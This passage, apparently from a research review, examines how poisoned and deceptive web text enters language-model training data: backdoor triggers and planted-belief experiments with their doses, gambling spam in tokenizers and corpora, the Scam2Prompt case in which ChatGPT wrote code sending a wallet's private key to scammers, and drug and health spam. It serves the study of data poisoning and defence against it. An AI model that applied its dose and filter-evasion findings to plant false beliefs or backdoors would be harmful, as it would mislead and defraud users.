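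A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so another 100 billion tokens of clean text add no examples of it followed by sensible writing. But a page promoting a false belief, such as that a supplement cures diabetes, competes with every honest page about treating diabetes, and a bigger corpus usually contains more of those. If the number of honest pages grows with the corpus, the number of false pages needed to outweigh them should grow too. Souly and colleagues tested only triggers, so this is a prediction rather than one of their findings.

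Their figure of 250 documents also may not apply when the planted text is short. Graf and colleagues combined it with their own inclusion rate and estimated that someone would have to attempt 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. But the documents in the trigger experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. So 250 comments would contain less than a twentieth as much planted text as 250 of those documents, and nobody has shown that this is enough.

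### When false statements compete with true ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the balance between true and false text. They further trained four pretrained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple questions, such as which animal runs fastest. Some statements gave the right answer (the cheetah) and the rest gave a plausible wrong one (the tiger).

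When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave wrong answers 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. The paper's abstract gives the rate as over 55 per cent for everything from 50 per cent false upwards, but the results at 50 per cent contradict this. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly constant, so the false text was replacing right answers with wrong ones, not just making the models less certain.

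In the capital-city experiments in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, the models' preferences shifted sharply as the number of false statements increased. The training text contained 465 true statements of each targeted country's capital. When the researchers added 500 false ones, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. When they added 1,000, the same models preferred the false capital every time. False statements made up about 21 per cent of all training tokens in the first case and 35 per cent in the second, far more than any single claim could reach on the web. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about the effect of the ratio of false to true statements, but little about the effect of a realistic quantity of false statements.

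The consistency of false pages probably matters as well as their number. Honest mistakes tend to differ from one another, while a coordinated campaign repeats the same falsehood. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on contradictory answers. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent on a measure of preference for the correct answer, which is above chance, while smaller models did no better than chance. In the main experiments, models of every size showed no preference for the truth when the wrong answers all followed one coherent false rule. Models did prefer the truth to one false rule of another kind, but the paper does not establish why. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason to treat 100 pages repeating one lie as more harmful than 100 pages with unrelated mistakes.

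The argument from competition is weaker for the many commercially useful claims that have no settled true answer. Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text containing a small share of planted exchanges, each favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They checked how often a model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the same company than to copies with the names swapped. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted exchanges making up 0.1 per cent of tokens raised this rate from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent.

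The table shows some of their results. The planted token counts are estimates, based on training sets of about 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Dose | Planted tokens | Shift before instruction training | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
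| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before instruction training, the shift follows the number of planted tokens more closely than their share of the training data. The first two models received similar amounts of planted text and shifted by similar amounts, although the share was ten times higher for the smaller model. The result for triggers was similar. The web contains plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus, but presumably few sentences stating which is better, so little of the training data directly contradicted the planted exchanges. A larger corpus may therefore protect less against planted claims like these than against a false claim about the capital of France.

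The effect is still much weaker than a trigger's. Half a million planted tokens shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 11 points, whereas 420,000 were enough to make models ten times its size write gibberish when the trigger appeared.

### What later training removes

People mostly use chatbots, which developers make by training base models further on example conversations and often on human preferences between answers. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested, this further training cut the planted shift in preference from 19.0 points to 2.6. Each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons, so the remaining 2.6 points could easily be chance, and raising the dose a hundredfold made no clear difference to what remained. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

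The form of the planted text also mattered. The table shows results for text that looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the team removed the speaker labels, making the text more like an ordinary web page, the largest model's shift was 18.2 points before instruction training and −0.3 after it.

Zhang and colleagues found more persistent effects. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a dose of 0.1 per cent of the tokens for each of four kinds of attack, and then applied both types of later training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One of these targeted beliefs, using 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. After both types of later training, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model still gave users the answer that Texas was slightly smaller than California. If the 100 comparisons shared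 the dose equally, each had about a million tokens of planted text.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results diverge. Zhang and colleagues used different data for the later training, included factual claims, and wrote all their planted text as chatbot conversations in the formats of five existing models. The conversational format may explain some of the persistence, given what happened when Graf and colleagues removed the labels. Most deceptive web pages don't look like chatbot conversations, so the lower estimate is probably the better guide to them. Zhang and colleagues found effects that persisted at doses as low as 0.001 per cent, but only for a trigger that produced gibberish, and they did not test beliefs below 0.1 per cent.

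Later training on other subjects may not correct a false belief. In one experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, researchers took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that never mentioned the countries concerned. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals worked much better. The models then preferred the right city in 98.8 per cent of comparisons, and they still made 82.7 per cent of choices correctly in the guessing game. The near-chance play after correction occurred when false statements had entirely replaced the true ones, which is less like the web, where both usually appear.

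A model can also repeat a false story without the details that an auditor would search for. The same researchers trained a model on Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The false posts made up 1.76 per cent of the data in a short run of further training. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires mentioned arrests for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 repeated the number 183.

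That run contained about 4,500 tokens of false text, much less than the pretraining experiments used. So little may have been enough because the model was trained on the posts last, with no later text to dilute their effect, whereas the effect of a false page in a pretraining corpus is diluted by the text before and after it. Developers who update a model on recent news might therefore need to check that text more carefully than the original corpus.

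### Topics with little honest text

If the balance of false and true text matters, topics that few honest people write about should be the easiest to corrupt. Suppose 25 false pages survive into a training set. They would make up 0.05 per cent of the pages on a topic with 50,000 honest pages, but a third on a topic with 50. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where a campaign of a given size can make up a much larger share of the text.

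Knowledge of rare facts is also weaker to begin with. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. False claims should therefore more easily override facts that the model has barely learned.

However, Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised or dated ones after the same exposure to false statements. Their experiment used the same mixture of true and false statements for every question, so it measured how easily different facts shift when that mixture is held constant. On the web the mixture varies by topic, and a thinly covered topic could be more exposed even if each false page about it does less damage. Their sample of 52 questions is also small, and the wrong answers to the common questions may have been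 easier to learn.

A more serious limit is that a model may learn nothing, true or false, from a few pages. If it hardly learns a topic, writing a third of the text on that topic does little for a deceiver. At 1,000 tokens each, 25 false pages contain 25,000 tokens. In the experiments on rival companies, about that much planted text shifted the smallest model by 3.0 points before instruction training and 1.8 after it.

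The most exposed topics are therefore likely to be those that somebody publishes a great deal about but that have few honest pages. Commercial examples might include a small company, a new product or a treatment with an invented name, where the seller may be almost the only person with a reason to write about it. Such topics can belong to subjects with little corruption on average. In a subject with a million pages, 150 planted pages about one small company raise the corruption rate by only 0.015 percentage points. But if just 50 honest pages mention the company, three-quarters of the training pages about it are planted. The company also gains only from answers about itself rather than about the subject as a whole.

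## Finance and gambling

Online casinos and investment scams take money directly from the people they attract rather than from advertisers. The payoff hypothesis therefore predicts heavy corruption in training text about gambling and finance. Researchers have found a lot of gambling spam in training data, but the amount varies enormously between developers. Financial deception is harder to count, partly because much of it reads like ordinary technical or commercial writing.

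### Gambling phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

The best-known evidence comes from a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token. In English, "t" and "h" might become "th", and "th" and "e" might later become "the". Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is common in the sample. Frequent strings merge first, so a token's number in the vocabulary roughly shows how common it was.

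OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, which later models, including GPT-5, also use. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled the roughly 1,660 Chinese tokens in this vocabulary that have three or more characters, and classed 46.6 per cent as polluted. Online gambling accounted for 27.7 per cent of all these long tokens and pornography for 13.2 per cent. The other polluted tokens concerned unofficial game servers, video streaming and odd fragments. Some polluted tokens looked innocent, such as "green grass", which refers to a pornographic app. For unclear phrases, annotators searched Google and checked whether at least three of the first five results were gambling or pornography.

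These labels mark unwanted text, whether or not it is deceptive. "Watch online" counts as polluted, and the gambling label covers lotteries as well as illegal casinos. Much of the text that produced the tokens is probably search spam, but a truthful casino advertisement would produce the same tokens.

Other developers also used web data, but their vocabularies contain far fewer such tokens. The table gives the paper's counts, with totals calculated from its percentages. A fine-tuned language model labelled the tokens in every vocabulary except GPT-4o's.

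| Vocabulary | Long Chinese tokens | Polluted | Gambling | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and successors | about 1,660 | 773 | 459 | 219 |
| BLOOM | about 7,000 | 118 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 2 to 3 | about 4,800 | 48 | 13 | 1 |
| GLM-4 | about 7,600 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | about 10,000 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | about 104 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | at most about 104 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

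The absence of gambling phrases from GPT-4's vocabulary is weaker evidence than it looks, because that vocabulary probably has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3's developers added 28,000 tokens to GPT-4's 100,000, and the combined vocabulary has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4's can hardly have more.

The Chinese models are a better comparison. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about six times as many long Chinese tokens as GPT-4o's, but none of them is about gambling. Six are classed as "adult", and these include the ordinary phrases for "sex life" and "sexual problem". DeepSeek trained its tokenizer on 24 gigabytes of multilingual text, and Alibaba's Qwen team added common Chinese words to GPT-4's vocabulary. Both presumably used cleaner Chinese text than OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

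A tokenizer's vocabulary reflects the text used to build it, which may differ from the text used to train the model. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0 per cent of the normal tokens but only 43.7 per cent of the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the polluted phrases were common in pretraining and rare in later training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have filtered out much of the gambling text after building the tokenizer, in which case the vocabulary makes the training set look more polluted than it was. When a prompt contained one polluted phrase, the models tended to produce others, which favours Zhang and colleagues' explanation because it suggests that the phrases had appeared together in the training text.

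### From a token's number to its share of the text

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The 1,000th most common word should appear about ten times as often as the 10,000th. Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on four open corpora, compared each token's number with its actual frequency, and fitted a curve of the form

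frequency = a × (token number)^b

where b is negative. Multiplying a token's estimated frequency by its length, and dividing by the total for all Chinese tokens, gives its share of the Chinese text.

The method was tested on mC4, a multilingual corpus that Google built from Common Crawl. Its curve implied that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted, whereas checking every token in the corpus gave 2.14 per cent. The estimate was the right order of magnitude but almost 50 per cent too high, and the method was less accurate for individual categories such as gambling.

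GPT-4o's training data is not available to check estimates against. Zhang and colleagues used the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token number 185,946 in the model's vocabulary. According to the curve, the name makes up 0.000085 per cent of the text. Since the name is only a tiny part of any page that mentions it, they estimated that such pages formed about 0.5 per cent of the Chinese training data. When they mixed pages of this kind into an open corpus at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

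They also report that the name appears 2.6 times as often as the Chinese for "hello". This is probably a mistake, because the two tokens have nearly the same number and the curve therefore gives them nearly the same frequency. Most of the reported difference seems to come from weighting by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

An otherwise ordinary Chinese news page from 2019 in mC4 has gambling phrases at the beginning and end, one of which appears 67 times. A filter that scores whole pages might keep it because of the news in the middle. A subject classifier would probably label it as news, so an audit by subject would attribute the gambling spam to news. The profits from online casinos can therefore lead spammers to corrupt text in subjects unrelated to gambling.

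### The same web in different corpora

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, measured 11 open Chinese corpora and put gambling alone at 23.17 per cent in mC4. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 2 to 3 per cent for all pollution, because it counts only tokens of at least three Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words are shorter than that, while casino brands and slogans are often longer, so gambling's share of long tokens is much larger than its share of the text. The paper's percentages are useful mainly for comparing one corpus with another.

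| Corpus | Gambling | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 0.56% | 76.10% |
| mC4 | 23.17% | 0.31% |
| CulturaX | 2.45% | 0.15% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1.61% | 1.95% |
| WanJuan | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| SkyPile | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| WuDao | 0.01% | 0.10% |

All seven corpora draw on the Chinese web, yet gambling's share is more than 500 times higher in mC4 than in SkyPile. Filtering and the choice of sources can explain this difference, unlike the payoff from gambling spam, which is the same whoever builds the corpus.

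The figures for mC4 also suggest that filters remove little beyond what they were designed to remove. mC4 takes its cleaning rules from C4, an English corpus. Those rules drop pages containing obscene words but have no equivalent for gambling, which would explain why mC4 has so little pornography and so much gambling. CulturaX combines mC4 with OSCAR, and its cleaning removed almost all of OSCAR's pornography but left a noticeable amount of mC4's gambling. In another corpus, ChineseWebText, keeping only pages with high quality scores cut gambling from 0.22 to 0.02 per cent and left adult text at 0.05 per cent.

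The supply of spam also changes over time. In Common Crawl's February snapshots, gambling fell from 5.31 per cent of long Chinese tokens in 2021 to 0.21 per cent in 2026, while adult text rose from 24.73 to 68.72 per cent. The growth in adult text explains only part of gambling's decline, because gambling also fell about tenfold as a share of non-adult tokens, from 7.1 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers note that China had stepped up enforcement against cross-border gambling, which is a kind of expected penalty included in the payoff formula. But one snapshot a year is weak evidence of a trend, and the share of adult text halved between 2023 and 2024 before more than doubling by 2026.

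Percentages of long tokens can overstate how bad a corpus's pages are. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a check in which annotators read about 200 texts in each of several languages from an earlier HPLT release. Pornography usually made up 0 to 2 per cent of the texts in a language, and at most 6 per cent, in Turkish. The annotators found none in the Chinese sample, though a sample of 200 could easily miss a rate of 1 per cent.

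Gambling spam is a problem in Thai too. In *Mangosteen*, Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) found pages from gambling sites, which are illegal in Thailand, in the Thai part of FineWeb2, a corpus of more than a thousand languages filtered in much the same way. The team listed gambling words and marked a page as gambling if it contained at least three of them. They added pages that a language model had identified as promoting gambling, had people check a sample, and trained a small classifier on these pages. They built a similar classifier for obscene text.

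After stricter quality rules and the removal of duplicates had reduced the Thai portion of FineWeb2 to 17.9 million documents, these classifiers and a filter for personal information cut it to 17.1 million. The paper doesn't report how many of the 800,000 removed documents concerned gambling. The earlier steps had probably removed many gambling pages already, because the team based its minimum length on the finding that Thai pages under 200 words were mostly low-quality text or came from pornographic and gambling sites.

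### A planted address in a trading script

The best-documented case in finance is from November 2024, when a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a program the chatbot had written. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the case using the conversation the user published. The user wanted a program to buy a cryptocurrency token, and ChatGPT's first versions contained nothing harmful. The user then required the purchase to go through Pump.fun, a popular trading platform that offered no official way for programs to place orders. ChatGPT's next version sent the order and the private key to the user's wallet to a third-party web address.

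Anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend everything in it. Legitimate services never ask for the key, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction without revealing the key. The program needed several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT before the user could run it. The thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes.

The thieves had published instructions for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, all of which programmers use and trust. The instructions closely matched the user's request because they described buying tokens from Pump.fun on Solana, the network the user had named. Few legitimate instructions were available, because Pump.fun had published none of its own. In August 2025 the fake service was still running at a slightly different address.

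One victim's $2,500 loss was far more than ordinary search spam earns per visit. At the 2011 rates, an ad-filled finance page would need about 88,500 visits to earn that much, and a page selling fake antivirus software would need about 2,000. A few hundred pages of false instructions would pay for themselves even if chatbots passed the address on to only one person, though nobody knows how typical this loss was.

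ChatGPT also may not have learned the address in pretraining. Pump.fun opened in January 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff that Chen and colleagues list for GPT-4o's training data. ChatGPT may have used a model with newer data or found the address by searching the web.

### Turning scam pages into coding requests

To measure how widespread the problem was, Chen and colleagues started with two lists of scam addresses, one kept by the makers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask and the other by the security company PhishFort. Together the lists had about 307,000 entries, but only 28,570 still led to a readable page. Three language models turned the text of these pages into 265,114 requests, mostly for code. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program for each request without searching the web. Three security services checked every web address in the programs,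 and a program counted as malicious if any service flagged any address in it.

On average, 4.24 per cent of programs were malicious. The rate ranged from 3.19 to 5.94 per cent across the 12 pairings of a model that wrote requests with a model that wrote code. About 44,000 of the 1.06 million programs contained a flagged address.

The 4.24 per cent figure doesn't measure how often ordinary coding requests return a scam address. The models that wrote the requests were told to use several keywords from a particular page and make each request likely to lead a chatbot there. Many requests also contained the scam address itself, so a model could produce malicious code just by following them. Of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to write malicious code, 1,991 mentioned a known scam address or site. Chen and colleagues don't give the proportion for the other requests, so it is unclear how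 much of the 4.24 per cent remains when the user hasn't supplied the address.

Chen and colleagues' second test is more informative on this point. From the 3,150 requests, they took all 1,159 that named no scam site and a random 400 of those that did. Three annotators removed the requests that weren't coding tasks, leaving 1,377, of which 1,035 named no scam site. Chen's team gave these to seven models released in 2025.

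| Model | Malicious, all 1,377 requests | Malicious, 1,035 requests naming no scam site | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

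The rates of malicious code barely change when the request doesn't name a scam site, so the models weren't just repeating addresses that users gave them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused two-fifths of the requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, Gemini produced malicious code 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so 25.6 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

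Chen and colleagues call this a stress test because they chose requests that four earlier models had failed. Some of those failures were probably due to chance. GPT-4o failed every request during selection, but its rate was 50 per cent in a later experiment on the same requests. The four weakest models in the table were only slightly better than that. All seven models are now at least a year old, and no one seems to have published a repeat on 2026 models, so current models may behave quite differently.

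### Memory or guesswork

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam pages have contaminated training data on a large scale. They inferred this from what the models wrote and didn't examine any training data. Part of their evidence is that models from different companies produced the same scam sites, including 2,029 that all four of the original models produced. This overlap is hard to explain unless the models had learned from similar pages or could work out the addresses from the requests.

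Guesswork could explain much of this overlap. If a request names a service called Example Wallet, a model that has never encountered the service may still generate examplewallet.com, and scammers often choose equally obvious addresses. Some candidate requests did name a service without giving its address, including one about a "Ton Incinerator platform" that the annotators rejected because it wasn't a coding task. If the models were guessing, their addresses should match on the site's name more often than on the rest of the address. The four models did share fewer full addresses (1,119) than sites, but partial memorization of real pages could produce the same pattern.

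A model may also have learned the address of a legitimate site that scammers later took over. Registration dates would help distinguish these explanations. If scammers first registered an address after a model's training data ended, the model must have guessed it. Repeating the test with invented services would show how often models guess an address when their training data contains none.

The user is in danger in all three cases. Removing a scam page before training could have prevented the harm if the model memorized the address from that page, but filtering the training data would not have helped if the model guessed the address.

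### Loans, investment advice and share promotion

The 1,377 requests are weak evidence of which financial subjects are most corrupted, because their mix of subjects reflects the two lists Chen and colleagues started with. About half concerned cryptocurrency and related technology, but one of the lists covered only scams of that kind. Another 99 concerned finance and investment outside cryptocurrency, and 15 concerned gaming and betting. Chen and colleagues don't give separate rates of malicious code for these groups.

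There is much less evidence on loans, investment advice and share promotion than on gambling or cryptocurrency scams. The 2006 searches for money terms left out investment, and Tang and colleagues counted paid articles about financial services in China, whether or not they were false.

Finance and gambling would also be hard to audit, because judging a loan review or a share tip means finding out who paid for the page or who owned the shares.

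The three also differ in their incentive to plant text. A promoter who wants to push up a share price needs people to buy within days, but a model trained on the promotion may not reach users for months, after the promoter has sold. Share promotion may still enter training data in large amounts because promoters publish it to deceive human readers. A lender or broker that wants customers for years has more to gain from influencing the model.

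### Why casino text is easier to filter than scam instructions

Gambling spam is easy to recognise because a page built to rank for casino searches has to mention casinos. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues needed only a word list and some labelled examples to start training a classifier. Adult spam can be just as easy to recognise. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search 26.5 million Slovak documents from FineWeb2 for systematic defects, without telling it what to look for. Every page of adult spam it identified had at least three matches on a list of profanities, and the corpus already recorded the number of matches.

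Word lists need updating because gambling brands change quickly, although general terms such as the word for "casino" persist. In the study of Chinese snapshots, the overlap between one year's gambling tokens and the next year's was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for normal text. A filter that looked at each word separately would also miss brands made up of harmless words, such as a gambling site whose name reads as "Philippines" followed by "apply for a PhD".

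A developer can discard gambling pages without deciding which are honest. If a filter removes 1,000 casino advertisements and 50 fair reviews of casinos, most models will be hardly any worse. Such a filter reduces the amount of gambling text, but if it removes honest and deceptive pages at the same rate, the corruption rate of the remaining gambling text doesn't change.

The same approach would do much more harm if applied to programming instructions or investment guides, because developers want models to learn from the honest ones. A filter would have to distinguish fraudulent pages from legitimate ones on the same subject, and the two may differ only in a single address. A blocklist would also miss the fake Pump.fun instructions that appeared on reputable sites.

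Checks on the quality of writing or code are unlikely to help much. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters on the output of tools that people use to spoil AI training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, supplies deliberately flawed code. The filters from StarCoder2, an open project for training models on code, kept 93.6 per cent of it, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the samples examined. FineWeb's filters kept only 3.0 per cent of the pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless generated text. Financial scams present the same difficulty as the flawed code, because both look like the useful material that the filter is meant to keep. The largest defect in the Slovak corpus was a machine-generated content farm that made up 5.32 per cent of the documents. The farm had passed FineWeb2's filters, and 86.6 per cent of its pages would also have passed stricter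 tests for language and duplication.

General safety filters also missed most of the malicious programs in the Scam2Prompt experiments. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the 3,452 programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4 per cent. Such programs contain nothing obscene or threatening, and the address in each looks like any other unless it is checked against a list of known scams. A new scam won't be on the list yet, but a knowledgeable reviewer could have caught the Pump.fun instructions at once because they told users to send their private keys.

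## Health

Health is a useful test of the payoff hypothesis because both the rewards for deception and the defences against it are strong. Ill people will pay for a remedy, and sellers who offer prescription drugs without a prescription face no competition from reputable pharmacies. But Google holds health pages to a stricter standard when it rates its results, and medical institutions publish lists of sources they trust. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, takes 476 trusted organisations from the links on MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's site for the public.

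### Hacked sites in drug searches

For *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin looked for hacked sites that send visitors to pharmacies. They sent Google 218 drug-related queries a day for most of the period from April 2010 to February 2011 and saved the top 64 results for each. These sites give a search engine's crawler the original page with drug phrases and links added, and they redirect people who click through from a drug search to a pharmacy. Everyone else, including the site's owner, sees the normal page.

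In the first six months, 32 per cent of the distinct pages in the results redirected visitors to pharmacies, and another 30 per cent were drug spam on blogs and forums. The results included 2,129 illicit pharmacies and nine legitimate ones, although the list used to recognise legitimate ones was probably incomplete. University sites were especially useful to the attackers, with .edu addresses making up 6 per cent of the hacked sites but 35 per cent of their total prominence in the results. This measure halves the value of an appearance for every ten places down the ranking.

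*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) continued the measurements until September 2013. The table shows its findings for 1.6 million results from November 2010 onwards.

| Type of result | Share |
|---|---|
| Hacked page redirecting to a pharmacy | 38.8% |
| Unlicensed pharmacy | 16.9% |
| Hacked page that redirected earlier or later | 5.9% |
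| Drug spam on blogs and forums | 7.1% |
| Drug text inserted into other hacked sites | 4.7% |
| Health information | 7.7% |
| Licensed pharmacy | 0.2% |
| Unclassified | 18.8% |

Almost three-quarters of the search results were abusive. Only 26 of the 218 queries clearly came from someone trying to get round the law, such as "vicodin without a prescription". Another 75 were innocent, such as "prozac side effects", and the rest could have been either. Redirecting pages were the most common type of result for all three groups, so people looking for information about a drug saw the same kind of spam as people trying to buy it illegally.

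These rates apply only to searches that attackers were known to target, not to health searches in general. The team built its set of 218 queries by starting with one that returned many hacked pages, collecting the drug phrases on those pages, and using them to find more. All the queries therefore concern drugs rather than symptoms or diseases.

Google's ranking change of February 2011 worked much less well in drug searches than against ad-filled sites. Google designed the change to demote low-quality sites, and a hacked university site probably doesn't look low-quality. The share of drug results that redirected fell by only 2.3 percentage points, then rose by 15.5 points between April and June. It reached almost 60 per cent in late 2012 before declining.

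### What a drug search is worth

Unlicensed pharmacies have trouble buying search ads. Google paid $500 million to settle a US government case over ads it had accepted from them, and Leontiadis and colleagues write that it now has safeguards against such ads. These pharmacies can instead hack a site that ranks well in search results. The price of a health ad, 85 cents a click in 2011, therefore doesn't reflect demand from some of the sellers with the most to gain from drug searches.

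In their first study, Leontiadis and colleagues estimated how many visits led to a sale. They calculated that hacked sites received about 20 million visits a month from drug searches. The pharmacies behind them shared a small number of payment sites, 21 of which received 855,000 visits a month, and about 75 per cent of the sites linking to those payment sites were pharmacies. The share of visits that led to payment was then

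0.75 × 855,000 / 20,000,000 = 3.2%

If only one in ten people who reached a payment site completed the purchase, the share would be 0.32 per cent. The team treats these figures as lower bounds, but they could be too high because the payment sites also served customers who came from spam email or went directly to a pharmacy.

At the $39 commission used earlier for drug sales, 1,000 visits would have earned between $125 and $1,250. The same number of visits to an ad-filled health page would have earned about $21. Selling unlicensed drugs therefore earned between 6 and 60 times as much per visit as showing health ads, and a ranking of subjects by ad price would not reflect this difference.

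### Drug terms and trending terms

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) compared drug searches with searches on other subjects. From March to August 2011, the researchers collected the top 100 results for 230 pharmacy terms and for a changing list of trending terms from Google, Alexa and Twitter. Their software visited each page twice, once posing as a user arriving from the search engine and once as Google's crawler. It counted a page as cloaked if the two copies differed substantially in wording and structure and the user's copy didn't match the snippet in the search results.

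| Search engine | Cloaked, pharmacy terms | Cloaked, trending terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9.4% | 1.11% |
| Yahoo | 7.7% | 0.84% |
| Bing | 4.0% | 0.25% |

The trending figures are averages up to 4 May. About 9 per cent of the cloaked Google results that the researchers checked by hand were harmless, which is far too few to explain an eightfold gap. The choice of terms explains some of the gap, since the pharmacy list came from a shop that spammers advertised. Rates varied widely within that list. The rate was 61 per cent for "viagra 50mg canada" and 7 per cent for the median term, which was still well above the average for trending terms.

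Higher earnings per visit probably don't explain the gap. Some cloaked pages for trending terms led to fake antivirus software, which earned about $1.25 a visit by Moore and colleagues' estimate. Drug pages would have earned that much only at the top of the estimated range. The researchers instead suggest that spammers have much longer to push drug pages up the rankings, because people search for the same drug names year after year, while a trending term is popular only briefly. This counts against the earlier suggestion that short-lived topics are especially easy targets, because they seem to be harder to target than Viagra, even if they are easier than mortgages.

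### What drug spam adds to a corpus

When Common Crawl visits a hacked site, it archives the page stuffed with drug phrases if the attackers' software recognises its crawler as a search crawler. Otherwise it archives the original page, and the hack doesn't affect the training data. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

A blocklist would have caught few of the stuffed pages. When Leontiadis and colleagues checked three lists of malicious sites, 95 per cent of the hacked sites were on none of them, although about two-thirds of the pharmacies were on at least one. Word lists are riskier for health than for casinos, because an honest page about heart disease may name the same drugs as a spam page. As with the gambling phrases on news pages, an audit by subject might count drug spam on a university's site under education.

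Drug spam may also teach a model few false beliefs about medicine. Much of it consists of drug names, prices and links, and it mainly deceives the search engine. Independent tests have found that illicitly sold drugs often contain the right ingredient in the wrong dose, so the dangerous deception is often about the product. A page claiming that a supplement cures diabetes is much more likely to mislead a model's users, but the pharmacy studies didn't count such pages.

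### Health claims in open corpora

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) come closest to a direct measurement in *Diagnosing our datasets*. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, including links between vaccines and autism and between Covid and 5G, and represented each as a pair of keywords. They examined how often documents in open pretraining corpora supported or refuted each claim, and asked models trained on those corpora about it. Some questions were neutral ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and others assumed the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"). They conclude that a "non-negligible portion" of the documents supported the claims and that models could repeat them.

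This shows that false health claims survive into corpora that developers have used, but it doesn't give a corruption rate for health. Jia and colleagues picked the claims because they were disputed, so false statements should be much more common among these documents than in health text as a whole. If 50,000 documents mentioned both vaccines and autism, and 20 per cent of them supported a link, those 10,000 documents would make up only 0.07 per cent of 15 million health documents. The count also combines deliberate deception with honest mistakes.

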